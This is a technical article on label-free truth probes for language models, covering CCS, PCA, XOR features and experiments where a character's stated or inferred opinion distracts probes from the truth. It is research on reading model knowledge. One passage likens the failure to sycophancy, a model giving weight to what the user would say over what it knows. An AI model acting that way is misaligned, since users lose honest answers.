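Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv] − (E[u] − E[v])²

Normalisation makes E[u] and E[v] zero, so the last term disappears. The sum E[u²] + E[v²] is large when both halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The term −2E[uv] is large when the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore rewards both properties in the CCS loss, although it combines them differently.

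Belrose and co-authors at the research group EleutherAI later built on this decomposition. They compare the negative correlation between u and v to the way a logically consistent person is unlikely to assert both a proposition and its negation with confidence. They also discuss requiring statements with similar meanings to get similar scores.

The table applies the identity to the toy model with B = 3, C = 3 and D = 1. The last column gives the symmetric CCS loss for a probe with a weight of 1 along the given direction and no constant.

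| Direction | Feature | E[u²] + E[v²] | −2E[uv] | Variance of differences | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Answer word, after normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| e₂ | Added word alone | 18 | −18 | 0 | 0.82 |
| e₃ | Added word XOR answer | 18 | 18 | 36 | 0.002 |
| e₄ | Truth | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.07 |

Marks was right that CCS should not learn a simple "Banana" detector, which has the worst loss in the table. PCA does not learn it either, since the detector's variance is zero. The XOR of the word with the answer scores better under both methods.

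The loss for truth is higher than for the word only because of the confidence term. Along e₄ the two outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, which are perfectly consistent but not very confident. A larger weight fixes this. With a weight of 3, the truth probe would have the same loss as the word probe has with a weight of 1, so the loss doesn't rule out the weaker feature. However, training starts with small weights and changes them gradually, so the loss falls faster along a strong feature. This would fit the experiments, where CCS tended towards prominent features but some seeds ended up elsewhere.

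### When PCA and CCS come apart

In the identity, a large variance in each half can outweigh a positive correlation between the halves. Suppose that along one direction each half has a variance of 10 and the halves have a correlation of +0.5, so they tend to lie on the same side of zero. The variance of their difference is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. Along another direction, each half has a variance of only 2 but the halves have a correlation of −1, so the variance of their difference is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. PCA picks the first direction, even though the halves of a contrast pair are supposed to be opposites.

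Something like this may happen in practice. When Schouten and Bloem read Llama-2-7B's activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer word, PCA on pair differences fell close to chance on three of their nine datasets. PCA scored 51% on statements about the locations of cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on a set of comparisons, while the median CCS probe scored 98%, 93% and 92%. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably found a direction with high variance overall. At the answer word, PCA and CCS had nearly the same accuracy on all three datasets, which suggests that the choice of token affects whether the methods behave alike.

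### How much work the consistency term does

Emmons's main argument was that the contrast pairs, and not the CCS loss, are responsible for most of the method's success. The evidence came from the original CCS paper, where three label-free methods used the same pairs:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| CRC-BSS, which looks for two tight clusters of differences | 69.8% | 4.3 |
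| CRC-TPC, which is PCA on pair differences | 69.2% | 4.7 |

The 70.1% figure for PCA quoted earlier also comes from Burns and colleagues. The simpler methods reach 98% and 97% of CCS's accuracy. Emmons suggested that even the remaining gap might have nothing to do with consistency, because CCS can learn a constant that shifts the boundary between its two groups, while the other methods always divide the pairs at zero. Comparing the methods with a measure that doesn't depend on where the boundary is, such as AUROC, would test this.

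Emmons also pointed to an older use of the same idea. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he". The top direction accounted for most of the variation and could be used to sort other words by gender. Emmons was wary of the result because ten pairs are few and the published graph showed only selected words. Still, the example illustrates that taking differences within pairs is a general way to find what the pairs differ in. The procedure isn't specific to truth, so whether it finds truth depends on how well the pairs isolate it.

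Farquhar and colleagues went a step further and compared the answers that CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of questions. Averaged over 10 CCS seeds, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independence would predict in every case. The researchers take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition does little. They add that the results may also apply to future methods, because two methods with such different motivations behave alike.

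Agreement above the independent level is only weak evidence that two methods use the same direction. Some questions are harder than others, and two methods applied to the same activations would probably share many mistakes even if their directions differed. The variance identity also weakens the inference about future methods. It implies that PCA, like CCS, rewards opposite values in the two halves of a pair, so the two methods are more alike than PCA's description suggests. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about a method that uses neither contrast pairs nor variance.

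Schouten and Bloem's more direct test was to train probes with only one of the two terms in the CCS loss. They used five datasets on which the full method worked well, with these mean accuracies:

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
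| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term is supposed to stop a probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If that were its only function, the term should be unnecessary when something else prevents those answers. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent them in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weights and by excluding directions in which the training data do not vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone still stayed between 58% and 77%.

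One explanation for this is that, when the length of the weights is fixed, a probe can become more confident only by turning towards directions along which the activations vary more. On film reviews, probes trained with the consistency term alone showed almost no alignment with the directions of greatest variance in the activations. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Probes trained with the full loss fell in between.

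This is the best evidence that CCS, and not just PCA, is inherently biased toward prominent features. Consistency still helped on film reviews, where accuracy with the confidence term alone was six points lower and varied much more from seed to seed. Truth was also probably prominent in the five datasets to begin with, so a method based only on prominence should do well on them.

Consistency alone works badly because a probe can achieve it along a direction in which activations hardly vary. A probe with weights of limited length then outputs about 0.5 for both halves, and the two outputs add up to nearly one whatever the text says. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that a probe should look for consistency relative to how much the activations vary. One version of their direct calculation in effect keeps only the −2E[uv] part of the identity. In the toy model, this would still favour the word,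 by 18 to 2. A version that divides by the variance would produce a tie, because word and truth both take perfectly opposite values in the two halves. A better measure of consistency can remove an unfair advantage for prominent features, but it can't distinguish truth from an equally consistent feature.

### Testing for XOR features

The experiments that changed Marks's mind used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Marks took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", regardless of whether they were true.

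Marks trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the statements, using layer 14 activations at the final full stop, and tested them on the other 20%. Some probes were trained to detect a single feature (the prefix "Alice:", the word "not", or truth). Others were trained to detect XORs, such as whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice:" and "not".

The natural benchmark for an XOR probe is 75% accuracy rather than 50%, because a linear probe that can read two features separately can also detect whether at least one of them is present. This matches the XOR in three of the four combinations and is wrong only when both features are present. In every case Marks tried, XOR probes were perfectly or nearly perfectly accurate. The XOR of "Alice:" and "not" was the most surprising case, since a model has no obvious reason to represent it.

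In another test, Marks split statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. Normalisation in CCS does the same, but groups statements by answer word instead of by "not". Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", as expected, but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice:" and its XOR with truth, as the toy model predicts for tw and ts after normalisation.

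Marks got similar results with the names at the end of the statement, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The random-text version is the closest to the prompts in the original experiment. In a later run with 10,000 such texts, a probe for "true" versus "false" did surprisingly badly. Marks attributed this to the position of "true" or "false", one word before the token whose activations the probe read.

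To test whether XOR features could arise by chance in any large network, Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights. This destroys what the model learned in training but keeps many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not" in the shuffled model, because a given word still produces the same numbers wherever it appears. The XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy, and the truth probe failed.

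Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which made another researcher suspicious. The small dataset probably explains these scores. If exactly half of the statements about India are true and the training set has more true ones than false, the test set must have more false ones than true. A probe that learned to associate India with truth would then do worse than chance. Marks repeated the test with the 10,000 texts partly to avoid this problem. The main result still holds, because an effect that lowers test scores could hardly produce nearly perfect ones.

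### Readable but faint

XOR features were easy to read in LLaMA-2-13B but weren't prominent. When Marks applied PCA to the activations, the word "not" appeared along the direction with the most variance and "Alice:" along the third. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction on.

This is consistent with the random-word experiment, in which an XOR was the most prominent feature, because the two analyses applied PCA to different data. Marks used the activations themselves, where simple features such as the presence of a word dominate. CCS and related methods start from normalised contrast pairs. In the toy model, normalisation removes the answer word and subtraction removes the added word, however large A and B are. Only the XORs remain, so a feature that was faint in the full activations can become the most prominent. Shah guessed that, without normalisation, CCS would just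 have learned the answer word in nearly all of the paper's experiments.

The low variance also helps explain why supervised probes often work on new kinds of text, a puzzle that troubled Marks more than CCS did. Suppose a probe learns to detect a feature a from texts in which another feature b is always +1. In those texts a and ab are identical, so the probe will give weight to both. If the two were equally strong, they would cancel out on new texts with b = −1, and the probe would do no better than chance.

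If the XOR is weaker, most of the problem disappears. With strengths of 1 for a and 0.5 for ab, the probe's score for a text with a = +1 would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in training and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on the new texts, so the answer is still right but with a smaller margin. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked fine on "Bob:" statements. Probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones, which suggests that the XOR of truth and negation is one of the stronger ones.

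### How general is it?

Marks's results do not hold in every model. Another researcher repeated the test on an unreleased model, using Amazon reviews with the prefixes "Alice" and "Bob". Probes detected the sentiment and the prefix with more than 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most about 75%, depending on the layer. Since detecting either feature would give about 75%, this result is not evidence of a separate XOR direction. The researcher called the finding preliminary and had low confidence in it. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, others found that an XOR probe exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at a particular stage of training.

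There is also a mathematical limit on how many XORs a model can make readable by a linear probe. XORs can combine three, four or more features, and the number of possible XORs roughly doubles with each new feature. A theorem by Forster implies that making every XOR of n features readable takes at least 2^(n/2) activations. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per token in each layer, enough for at most 24 features. Any realistic model of language needs far more features than that, so it can make only a small fraction of the possible XORs readable this way. Shah expected XORs of two features to be common and larger combinations to quickly become rare.

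### Why would a model hold such features?

One explanation is that XORs are useful. There are 16 possible rules for combining two yes-or-no features, and a linear probe that can read only those features can express 14 of them, all except the XOR and its opposite. A model that adds a direction for the XOR makes all 16 available to later layers, which is why Shah thought a model might do this by default. XORs are clearly useful for negation, because whether "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true depends on the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether it would be true without that word.

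Schouten and Bloem have since found this combination in Llama-2-7B. They varied both the country and the presence of "not" in statements about cities, and found three directions at right angles to one another. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether "not" was present. This replicates a 2024 result by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. Each of the three features is the XOR of the other two, up to a reversal of sign, so which one counts as "derived" depends on how they are described. Truth, which is as much an XOR as the others, had the strongest contrast here.

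Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the combination of "banana" and "true". Early layers might compute many combinations in case later layers need them. If so, models trained to use as few active components as possible should have fewer such features, which someone could test.

The other family of explanations treats XORs as by-products. On one account, a network represents a feature slightly differently when another feature is present, for example because both rely on some of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If the direction for a is d on average, but shifts by +δ when b is present (+1) and by −δ when b is absent (−1), then the contribution of a to the activations is

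a·(d + b·δ) = a·d + ab·δ

The second term is an XOR along the direction δ. It can arise without any part of the network being dedicated to computing it. If the interference is small, the XOR will be weak, as Marks observed.

A related account starts from features that the model does have reason to compute. A model may well have a feature for the name Michael Jordan, which requires both "Michael" and "Jordan". If a and b are now 0 or 1, then

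a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

so a linear probe that can read a, b and the AND can also read the XOR. Unrelated features such as "Alice:" and "not" have no natural combination of this kind, but a probe might piece one together from many other features that are loosely correlated with it. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, while finding it surprising that such indirect signals would give nearly perfect accuracy. A later analysis of small artificial networks reached a similar conclusion by another route: circuits that a network learns for one logical operation tend to make the others readable as well.

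Fabien Roger tested the by-product idea on artificial data by passing lists of +1s and −1s through ten random network layers. XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models hold a lot of information redundantly, but Roger was unsure whether they hold it redundantly enough for this to happen. The XOR probe on the shuffled version of LLaMA did not beat the 75% benchmark, which is also evidence against random layers being the whole explanation.

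These explanations can all be partly right, and Shah expected both usefulness and accident to play a role. But they differ on which distractors are likely to mislead a probe. If XORs are mostly by-products, most will be faint, and a probe will recover one instead of truth only when truth is also faint or when the prompt makes the distractor unusually strong, as a stray word might if it falls on the token the probe reads. If models strengthen the combinations they use, the more serious competitors to truth are features that help predict the text.

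## Alice's opinion, stated outright and left to be inferred

Other people's opinions are a more serious problem for label-free truth probes than stray words. Film reviews rarely end in an unrelated word like "Banana", but text often reports what somebody thinks, and keeping track of that helps a model predict how the text will continue. Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with a character named Alice to test whether the probes would recover her opinion instead of the correct answer. In one, the prompt states her opinion of each film review. In the other, the prompt describes her politics, and the model has to infer her opinion.

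### An expert whom everyone copies

In the prompt with the stated opinion, Alice is an expert at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. The sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" follows the review, and the question "What do you think?" comes next. The prompt ends with "I think it is positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

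The researchers chose Alice's opinions at random and used the same opinion in both halves of a pair. She is therefore right only about half the time, despite the introduction, so a probe that always agrees with her scores about 50% on sentiment, as with the stray words.

The table shows what happened on Chinchilla-70B. Farquhar and colleagues again published plots without exact figures, so the entries are only rough levels.

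| Method | Sentiment accuracy, default prompt | Sentiment accuracy, with Alice | Distractor accuracy (agreement with Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on pair differences | High | Low | High |
| k-means | High | Low | High |
| CCS | High | Low | High, with no split between seeds |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | High | High | Not trained to find it |

With "Banana" and "Shed", only some CCS seeds had found the added word. With Alice's opinion, the seeds no longer split this way, so picking a different one would hardly have helped. When the researchers plotted the activations along the three directions of greatest variation, the points formed two main groups according to Alice's opinion. Each group had subgroups according to the review's real sentiment, which was still present but less prominent than her opinion.

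This experiment also avoids a weakness of the random-word prompts, where the probe took its input from the stray word instead of the answer word. Here the answer word comes last in both the default and the modified prompt, so a change of position can't explain the result. Besides Alice's opinion, the modified prompt adds an introduction and a question, which may explain some of the drop in sentiment accuracy but can't explain why the probes agree with randomly assigned opinions.

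Farquhar and colleagues wrote similar prompts for the other two datasets. On BoolQ, Alice thinks the answer is "true" or "false", and on DBpedia she thinks it is "choice 1" or "choice 2". Across the three datasets and three models, the label-free methods usually found Alice's view. Stray words had a less consistent effect. With stray words in the DBpedia prompts, for example, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer in Chinchilla. Laurito and colleagues later got a similar result with Alice's stated opinion on Mistral-7B. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on maths problems with distracting features added to each prompt.

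An expert's opinion thus seems to be a stronger distractor than a random word. It is unknown how much of this effect comes from Alice's expertise, because every version of the prompt describes her as an expert whom everyone copies. An easy way to test this would be to compare a prompt in which she is a stranger with no particular knowledge.

### Repeating the opinion

The researchers also varied how many times the prompt states Alice's view, from zero to seven. The extra sentences restate her view in different words, such as "She says it's clearly positive" and "She says definitely positive". For Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention was enough for the probes to track her opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL, the instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, needed several. The main results for that model use five mentions, and even then its CCS results varied more across seeds than those of the other models.

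This supports the idea that the probes recover the most prominent feature. Repeating an opinion adds no information about the review and almost none about Alice, but it makes her opinion a larger part of the text. In the toy model from the previous section, C is the strength of the distractor and D the strength of truth. If each mention added 1 to C, and D was 3.5, PCA would sort the reviews by sentiment up to three mentions and by Alice's opinion from four onwards. T5-FLAN-XXL behaved roughly like this.

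The test has two limitations. In one of the added sentences, Alice is sure that "you" also think the review is positive, which puts pressure on the next speaker as well as repeating her view. The researchers also measured how the probes answered, not how strongly the activations represented the opinion at each step.

Farquhar and colleagues again suspect that instruction tuning explains the difference between the two T5 models, but a few more sentences from Alice were enough to overcome that difference.

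### No safe layer

A possible defence is that the probes read the wrong layer. A model might compute what is true in its early layers and what a character would say only in later ones, in which case a probe on an early layer could find truth. Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's authors, mentioned this hope in an interview on the research podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024).

The researchers repeated the experiment across the layers of Chinchilla, with one mention of Alice's view, and found the same problem in every layer. This is weak evidence against the simplest form of the hope. Alice's opinion is a single word in the prompt, while judging the review requires understanding a long passage, so the model might well work out the opinion first. A fairer test would use a character whose view is harder to work out than the truth, but the researchers compared layers only with stated opinions.

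With the default prompt, PCA and k-means did as well as or better than CCS across the layers. This adds to the evidence that the contrast pairs matter more than the consistency term.

### Did the probes find what Alice believes?

The probes' answers matched Alice's opinion, but they may not have detected a representation of her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that a much simpler feature would explain the results equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's sentence and once in the answer, and the probes may only detect whether the two words match. Repeating Alice's opinion doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because each added sentence repeats the same word.

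In BoolQ, Alice's opinion is written as "true" and the answer as "True", so a feature that required identical tokens would not respond. This is only weak evidence against word-matching, because a model probably represents the two spellings in nearly the same way.

In the interview, Varma also raised the possibility that the probe may just track which word the model expects next. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so when somebody says "I think it is", the next word is likely to be hers.

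These three explanations give matching answers for every text in the actual prompts, but their answers would differ with other wordings. The table shows the original wording and three invented ones, with one possible answer for each.

| What the prompt says | Answer | Agrees with Alice? | Same word? | Expected next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice thinks it is positive", and everyone copies her | positive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
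| "Alice loved it", and everyone copies her | positive | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Alice doesn't think it is negative", and everyone copies her | negative | No | Yes | No |
| "Alice thinks it is positive", and everyone says the opposite | positive | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe that detects agreement with Alice would accept the answer in the first, second and fourth rows. A word-matching probe would reject the second and accept the third, and a probe for the expected word would reject the last two. Farquhar and colleagues did not run this comparison.

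These methods can miss the truth whichever explanation is right, because none of the three features is the sentiment of the review. Varma made this point about the expected word in particular. CCS was meant to recover the truth even when a model's output is misleading, so a probe that recovers the output has failed. The explanation does matter for the further claim that probes pick up the beliefs of simulated characters, which are people described in a prompt whose views the model may represent to predict the text. The stated-opinion experiment is consistent with that claim but isn't strong evidence for it.

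### A more natural feature than "Banana XOR positive"

Agreement with Alice has the same mathematical form as the combination of an answer and a stray word. Let a be +1 if Alice says "positive" and −1 if she says "negative", and let t be +1 or −1 for the answer word, as before. The answer agrees with her when a·t = +1. Normalisation and subtraction affect a·t exactly as they affect t·w, the combination of the answer with "Banana" or "Shed", so they remove neither product.

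The difference is in what the two features are good for. Suppose a text says that Alice, an expert, thinks a review is positive, and somebody replies, "I think it is negative". The next sentence will probably explain the disagreement. If the reply agrees with her, there is less to explain and the text is more likely to move on. A model trained to predict text therefore has a reason to represent agreement, and to represent it strongly at the very token that the probe reads. Whether "positive" appears with "Banana" or with "Shed" has no comparable use. (Word-matching is useful too, since words that have already occurred in a text tend to recur.)

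Rohin Shah made a similar point in a discussion of XORs with Sam Marks. Shah thought "true according to Alice" was a much less strange feature than a combination of truth and "banana", because keeping track of what Alice believes seems useful for a model. Marks agreed and found this somewhat reassuring, because there are too many arbitrary combinations of features to control for them all, whereas distractors like Alice's opinion might be few enough to manage. But these distractors are also more likely to occur in real data, and more likely to be prominent when they do.

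Filan suggested to Varma that the two experiments show different kinds of failure. On this account, the probe attaches the wrong proposition to the word "positive" in the "Banana" experiment, whereas in the Alice experiment it has the right proposition, that the review is positive, but recovers the wrong person's view of it. Varma instead saw a spectrum, in which the model always combines the answer word with something else in the text, whether the review, a character's view of it, or an irrelevant word. Varma also likened the problem to sycophancy, where a model may have the right information but gives more weight to what the user would say.

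### Alice the anti-capitalist

A careful user of CCS could remove sentences like "Alice thinks it is positive" from the data. That is harder when a character's view has to be inferred from a general description, as in the other Alice experiment. The prompt there never states her answer to the final question, so that answer can't match an earlier word.

The texts come from DBpedia, which has fourteen topics, including company, animal and film. Each question offers two topics, the correct one and one chosen at random from the other thirteen. The prompt gives three worked examples before the question, and Alice picks a topic in each. The default and modified prompts use the same examples but differ in her answers and the comments on them.

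| Example text | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Alice, default | Alice, anti-capitalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An album by the band Union | Album | Building | 1 | 1 |
| Phase, an audio company | Company | Animal | 1 | 2 |
| Thai Beverage, a drinks company | Album | Company | 2 | 1 |

In the modified prompt, Alice is an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "Company" even when that would be the usual answer. She always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she doesn't like capitalism. The text to classify comes next, then Alice's answer, which is "Choice 1" in one half of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

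Farquhar and colleagues call this an implicit opinion, though it is only partly implicit, since the prompt states Alice's rule and includes a warning that she won't say "Company" in the next example. The model still has to recognise that a text is about a company and apply the rule to the choices. The description of Alice is also the same for every text, so unlike "Banana" or a stated opinion, it adds no word that differs from one question to the next.

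### Why half the texts are about companies

If the fourteen topics were equally common, about 7% of the texts would be about companies, the only topic Alice gets wrong. A probe that always matched her opinion would then be about 93% accurate. The researchers therefore used a dataset in which half of the texts are about companies, so that Alice's opinion differs from the truth half the time.

The best-of-two scoring rule can hide what a probe has learned here. A probe that follows Alice perfectly is right on half of this dataset, so it scores 50% whichever of its two outputs is taken to mean "true". The rule could just as easily choose the reading that makes the probe right about companies and wrong about everything else.

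Farquhar and colleagues solved this by using only the non-company texts to decide which of a probe's two groups counts as "true". Alice is right about those texts, so the groups are labelled correctly both for a probe that tracks her opinion and for one that tracks the truth. On the company texts, the truth probe should then score 100% and the Alice probe 0%. Under the usual rule, accuracy can't fall below 50%.

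### Almost half the CCS seeds followed her

With the default prompt, the probes on Chinchilla were accurate on both company and non-company texts. With the modified prompt, the CCS probes split into two groups on the company texts, and almost half of the 50 seeds produced probes that gave Alice's wrong answers. CCS remained fairly accurate on the other topics, so these probes had not simply stopped working.

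PCA and k-means still classified most company texts correctly. In terms of the toy model, the correct answer was probably still the strongest feature in the pair differences, and some CCS seeds found a weaker one. The same thing had happened on DBpedia with "Banana" and "Shed".

The original CCS procedure keeps only the seed with the lowest loss, which here would have produced either a truth probe or an Alice probe. Farquhar and colleagues don't report which group had the lower loss. Varma told Filan from memory that in the random-word experiment, the lower-loss probes were the ones that had found the distractor. If so, the selection rule would have favored the distractor in that experiment, but the company texts could be different because the distractor seems to have been the weaker feature in them.

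The default result is also ambiguous. Alice answers every example correctly in the default prompt, so a probe that tracks what she will say can't be distinguished from one that tracks the truth. In a post published alongside the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raise this as a general objection to the evidence for CCS. They argue that a probe that matches human labels may be tracking what some simulated character knows, where that character happens to agree with the people who wrote the labels.

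### Four clusters, and what they contain

Farquhar and colleagues argue that PCA and k-means were affected too, even though their accuracy hardly changed. When they plotted the pair differences for the modified prompt, they saw four clusters, divided by which choice was correct and by whether the text was about a company. They describe the split between company and non-company texts as a split by Alice's opinion, which a probe might have used to sort the questions.

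These are different divisions, as the four possible cases show.

| Text | Correct choice | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 2 |
| Company | 2 | 1 |
| Other topic | 1 | 1 |
| Other topic | 2 | 2 |

A probe that separated company texts from the rest would put the first two rows together, although Alice answers them differently. Its output would match her answers, and also the truth, about half the time. To recover Alice's opinion, a probe has to group the first row with the fourth and the second with the third, which requires another XOR, of the correct choice and the company topic.

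The plot suggests that describing Alice as an anti-capitalist made the company topic more prominent. That could be a problem for PCA, but the resulting probe would detect the topic rather than Alice's opinion. The evidence that her answers can be recovered from the activations comes from the CCS seeds that gave right answers on other topics and wrong answers on companies.

### What counts as true in a sentence about Alice

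The prompt's final line also complicates the result, because it is about which answer Alice gives, not which topic is correct. If the text is about a company and choice 1 is correct, the statement that Alice says "Choice 2" is still true given the prompt's description of her. A probe that followed Alice could therefore be tracking the truth of the sentence as written, and the label "incorrect" would be based on the text's topic, which the sentence makes no claim about.

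The stated-opinion prompt has a milder version of this problem. "I think it is positive" is a claim about the speaker, and according to the prompt, everyone copies Alice.

This is a reason to be careful about describing the experiments as cases where a probe preferred falsehood, but it does little to make label-free methods more useful in practice. Their users want the answer to a particular question. The loss doesn't specify which question a probe should answer, and in the company experiment, probes trained on identical data with identical settings answered two different ones. Testing a prompt that ended with "The correct topic is choice 1" and mentioned Alice only in the examples would show how much the wording matters. It would also make her answer less obvious as the next word. That obviousness could still explain why some CCS seeds matched her opinion.

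### The T5 models

The company result did not carry over to the T5 models. On T5-11B, CCS was right about 60% of the time on non-company texts and much more often on company texts, whichever prompt the researchers used. They think the probes mostly learned to tell companies from everything else and could not distinguish the other thirteen topics. PCA and k-means gave similar results with less variation between seeds. If the probes couldn't recover the topics in the first place, the T5-11B results provide little evidence about whether Alice's opinion can displace them.

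T5-FLAN-XXL is a better test, because the probes were highly accurate on both kinds of text with the default prompt. They stayed highly accurate with the anti-capitalist prompt, so they were still finding the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. The direction of greatest variation separated the texts by which choice was correct, but the texts also grouped by company and non-company, and they think this could easily have been the main grouping instead. Even then, the probe would have detected the topic, not Alice's view. They suspected that repeating her opinion would have had an effect, as it did in the film-review experiment, but left this for later work.

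The stated-opinion result has much broader support than the company result, which comes from one method, on one model, with about half of the seeds. But the company result is harder to explain by word-matching, so it is better evidence that a probe can detect an opinion that a model has to infer from a description of a person. Neither experiment shows that a model stores Alice's beliefs in the same form as its own information about the world, or that characters' views displace the truth when a prompt doesn't draw attention to those views.

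### Beliefs that nobody states

A more convincing demonstration would use views that the text only suggests. In an example Varma gave Filan, a text contains a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not. A model may infer what sort of person is writing and predict more such statements. If the next statement is false but Republicans would typically accept it, the activations might represent both that it is false and that the presumed author would accept it. Both features would take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so consistency couldn't distinguish them, and it is unclear which would be more prominent.

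Farquhar and colleagues had already tried to produce something like this. They built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for signs that CCS was recovering those beliefs. They report in their post that the attempt failed and that they got many low-accuracy probes that were inconsistent with one another.

They list five possible reasons:

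- The hypothesis was wrong, and CCS does not recover such beliefs.
- Chinchilla, a model from early 2022, was not capable enough to notice the pattern. They consider this moderately likely.
- Their code contained a bug, which they also consider moderately likely. They had spent long enough on it to expect to find any obvious one.
- CCS was not finding robust directions of any kind, which they consider likely.
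- The probes did not carry over from the training data to the examples the researchers used to interpret them. This definitely happened, and may explain the results by itself.

Varma described similar trouble with other experiments. The team often got probes that followed neither the truth nor the intended distractor. They tried to interpret these probes by reading the examples each one grouped together, but usually couldn't find an explanation.

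The authors polled after the political experiment were less confident in their hypothesis than before, but most still gave it a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. These figures are high for a hypothesis whose most direct test had just failed, though the test could have failed for so many reasons that the result gave them little cause to change their minds. Their confidence seems to rest mainly on a theoretical argument that capable models will represent many people's beliefs, and that those beliefs will be as consistent as knowledge is. The Alice experiments give that argument some support, but in both of them the prompt tells the model what Alice thinks or how she will answer. The political dataset was the attempt to do without such help, and its probes did not recover the truth either.

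## Three wordings of the same question

In the experiments with stray words and with Alice, Farquhar and colleagues planted a feature and checked whether the probes found it. In another experiment, they put the same questions to the models in three wordings that a user of CCS might well choose, without planting a feature, and compared the accuracy of the resulting probes.

### Instructions for Professor Smith

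The questions come from TruthfulQA, a difficult test built around misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. It supplies true and false answers to each question, and the researchers inserted one at random. Every wording then asks whether the answer is true or false, and one half of the contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False". The wordings differ only in the text before the question.

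| Wording | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Default | None |
| Literal | Instructions to take each question literally and as being about the real world, to research each answer carefully, to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain |
| Professor | The same instructions, introduced as ones that Professor Smith received |

The instructions come from Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created TruthfulQA and found that models wrote better answers when the prompt included them. Farquhar and colleagues copied the text word for word so that they would test a prompt people might use anyway. They added the literal version in case the mention of a character made a difference.

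On Chinchilla-70B, the label-free methods did poorly with the default wording and better with either set of instructions. The improvement was larger for PCA and k-means than for CCS. The paper plots these accuracies without giving exact figures. In plots of the activations, true and false answers formed no visible groups under the default wording but separated somewhat more clearly under the other two.

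The T5 models add little evidence about the effect of wording. On T5-11B, the methods mostly performed at chance whatever the wording. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the differences between wordings were less systematic, although k-means did clearly better with the professor wording.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. That is a little too strong, because the instructions can change which answer is right. For example, saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is correct as a report of a superstition but false as a claim about the world. The default wording allows both readings, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer question.

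### The ceiling stayed put

Laurito and colleagues looked through TruthfulQA by hand and found so many ambiguous questions that they doubted results based on it. When they ran the three wordings on it, accuracy varied too much between probes to support any conclusion. For their main test, they instead used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. As in their random-word test, they trained the probes on Mistral-7B and tested them on held-out data.

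| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA on pair differences | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, average | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

PCA was 15 points below the supervised ceiling with the default wording, but only 2 points below with either set of instructions. CCS also improved, but by less. Cluster normalisation, the paper's technique for removing distractors, changed none of these averages by more than a point.

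The constant ceiling suggests that truth was about equally readable under all three wordings but differed in prominence. In the toy model, instructions that strengthened truth or weakened its strongest competitor could raise PCA's accuracy without changing the ceiling.

The toy model allows only 50% or 100%, but the real figure under the default wording was 66%. PCA would score 66% if its top direction tracked something that agrees with truth on two claims out of three, such as how familiar a claim sounds. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has identified what these probes were tracking.

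There is independent evidence that added text can change how strongly the activations represent truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that adding context changes both the orientation and the relative magnitude of the direction that separates true from false statements, by amounts that depend on the layer.

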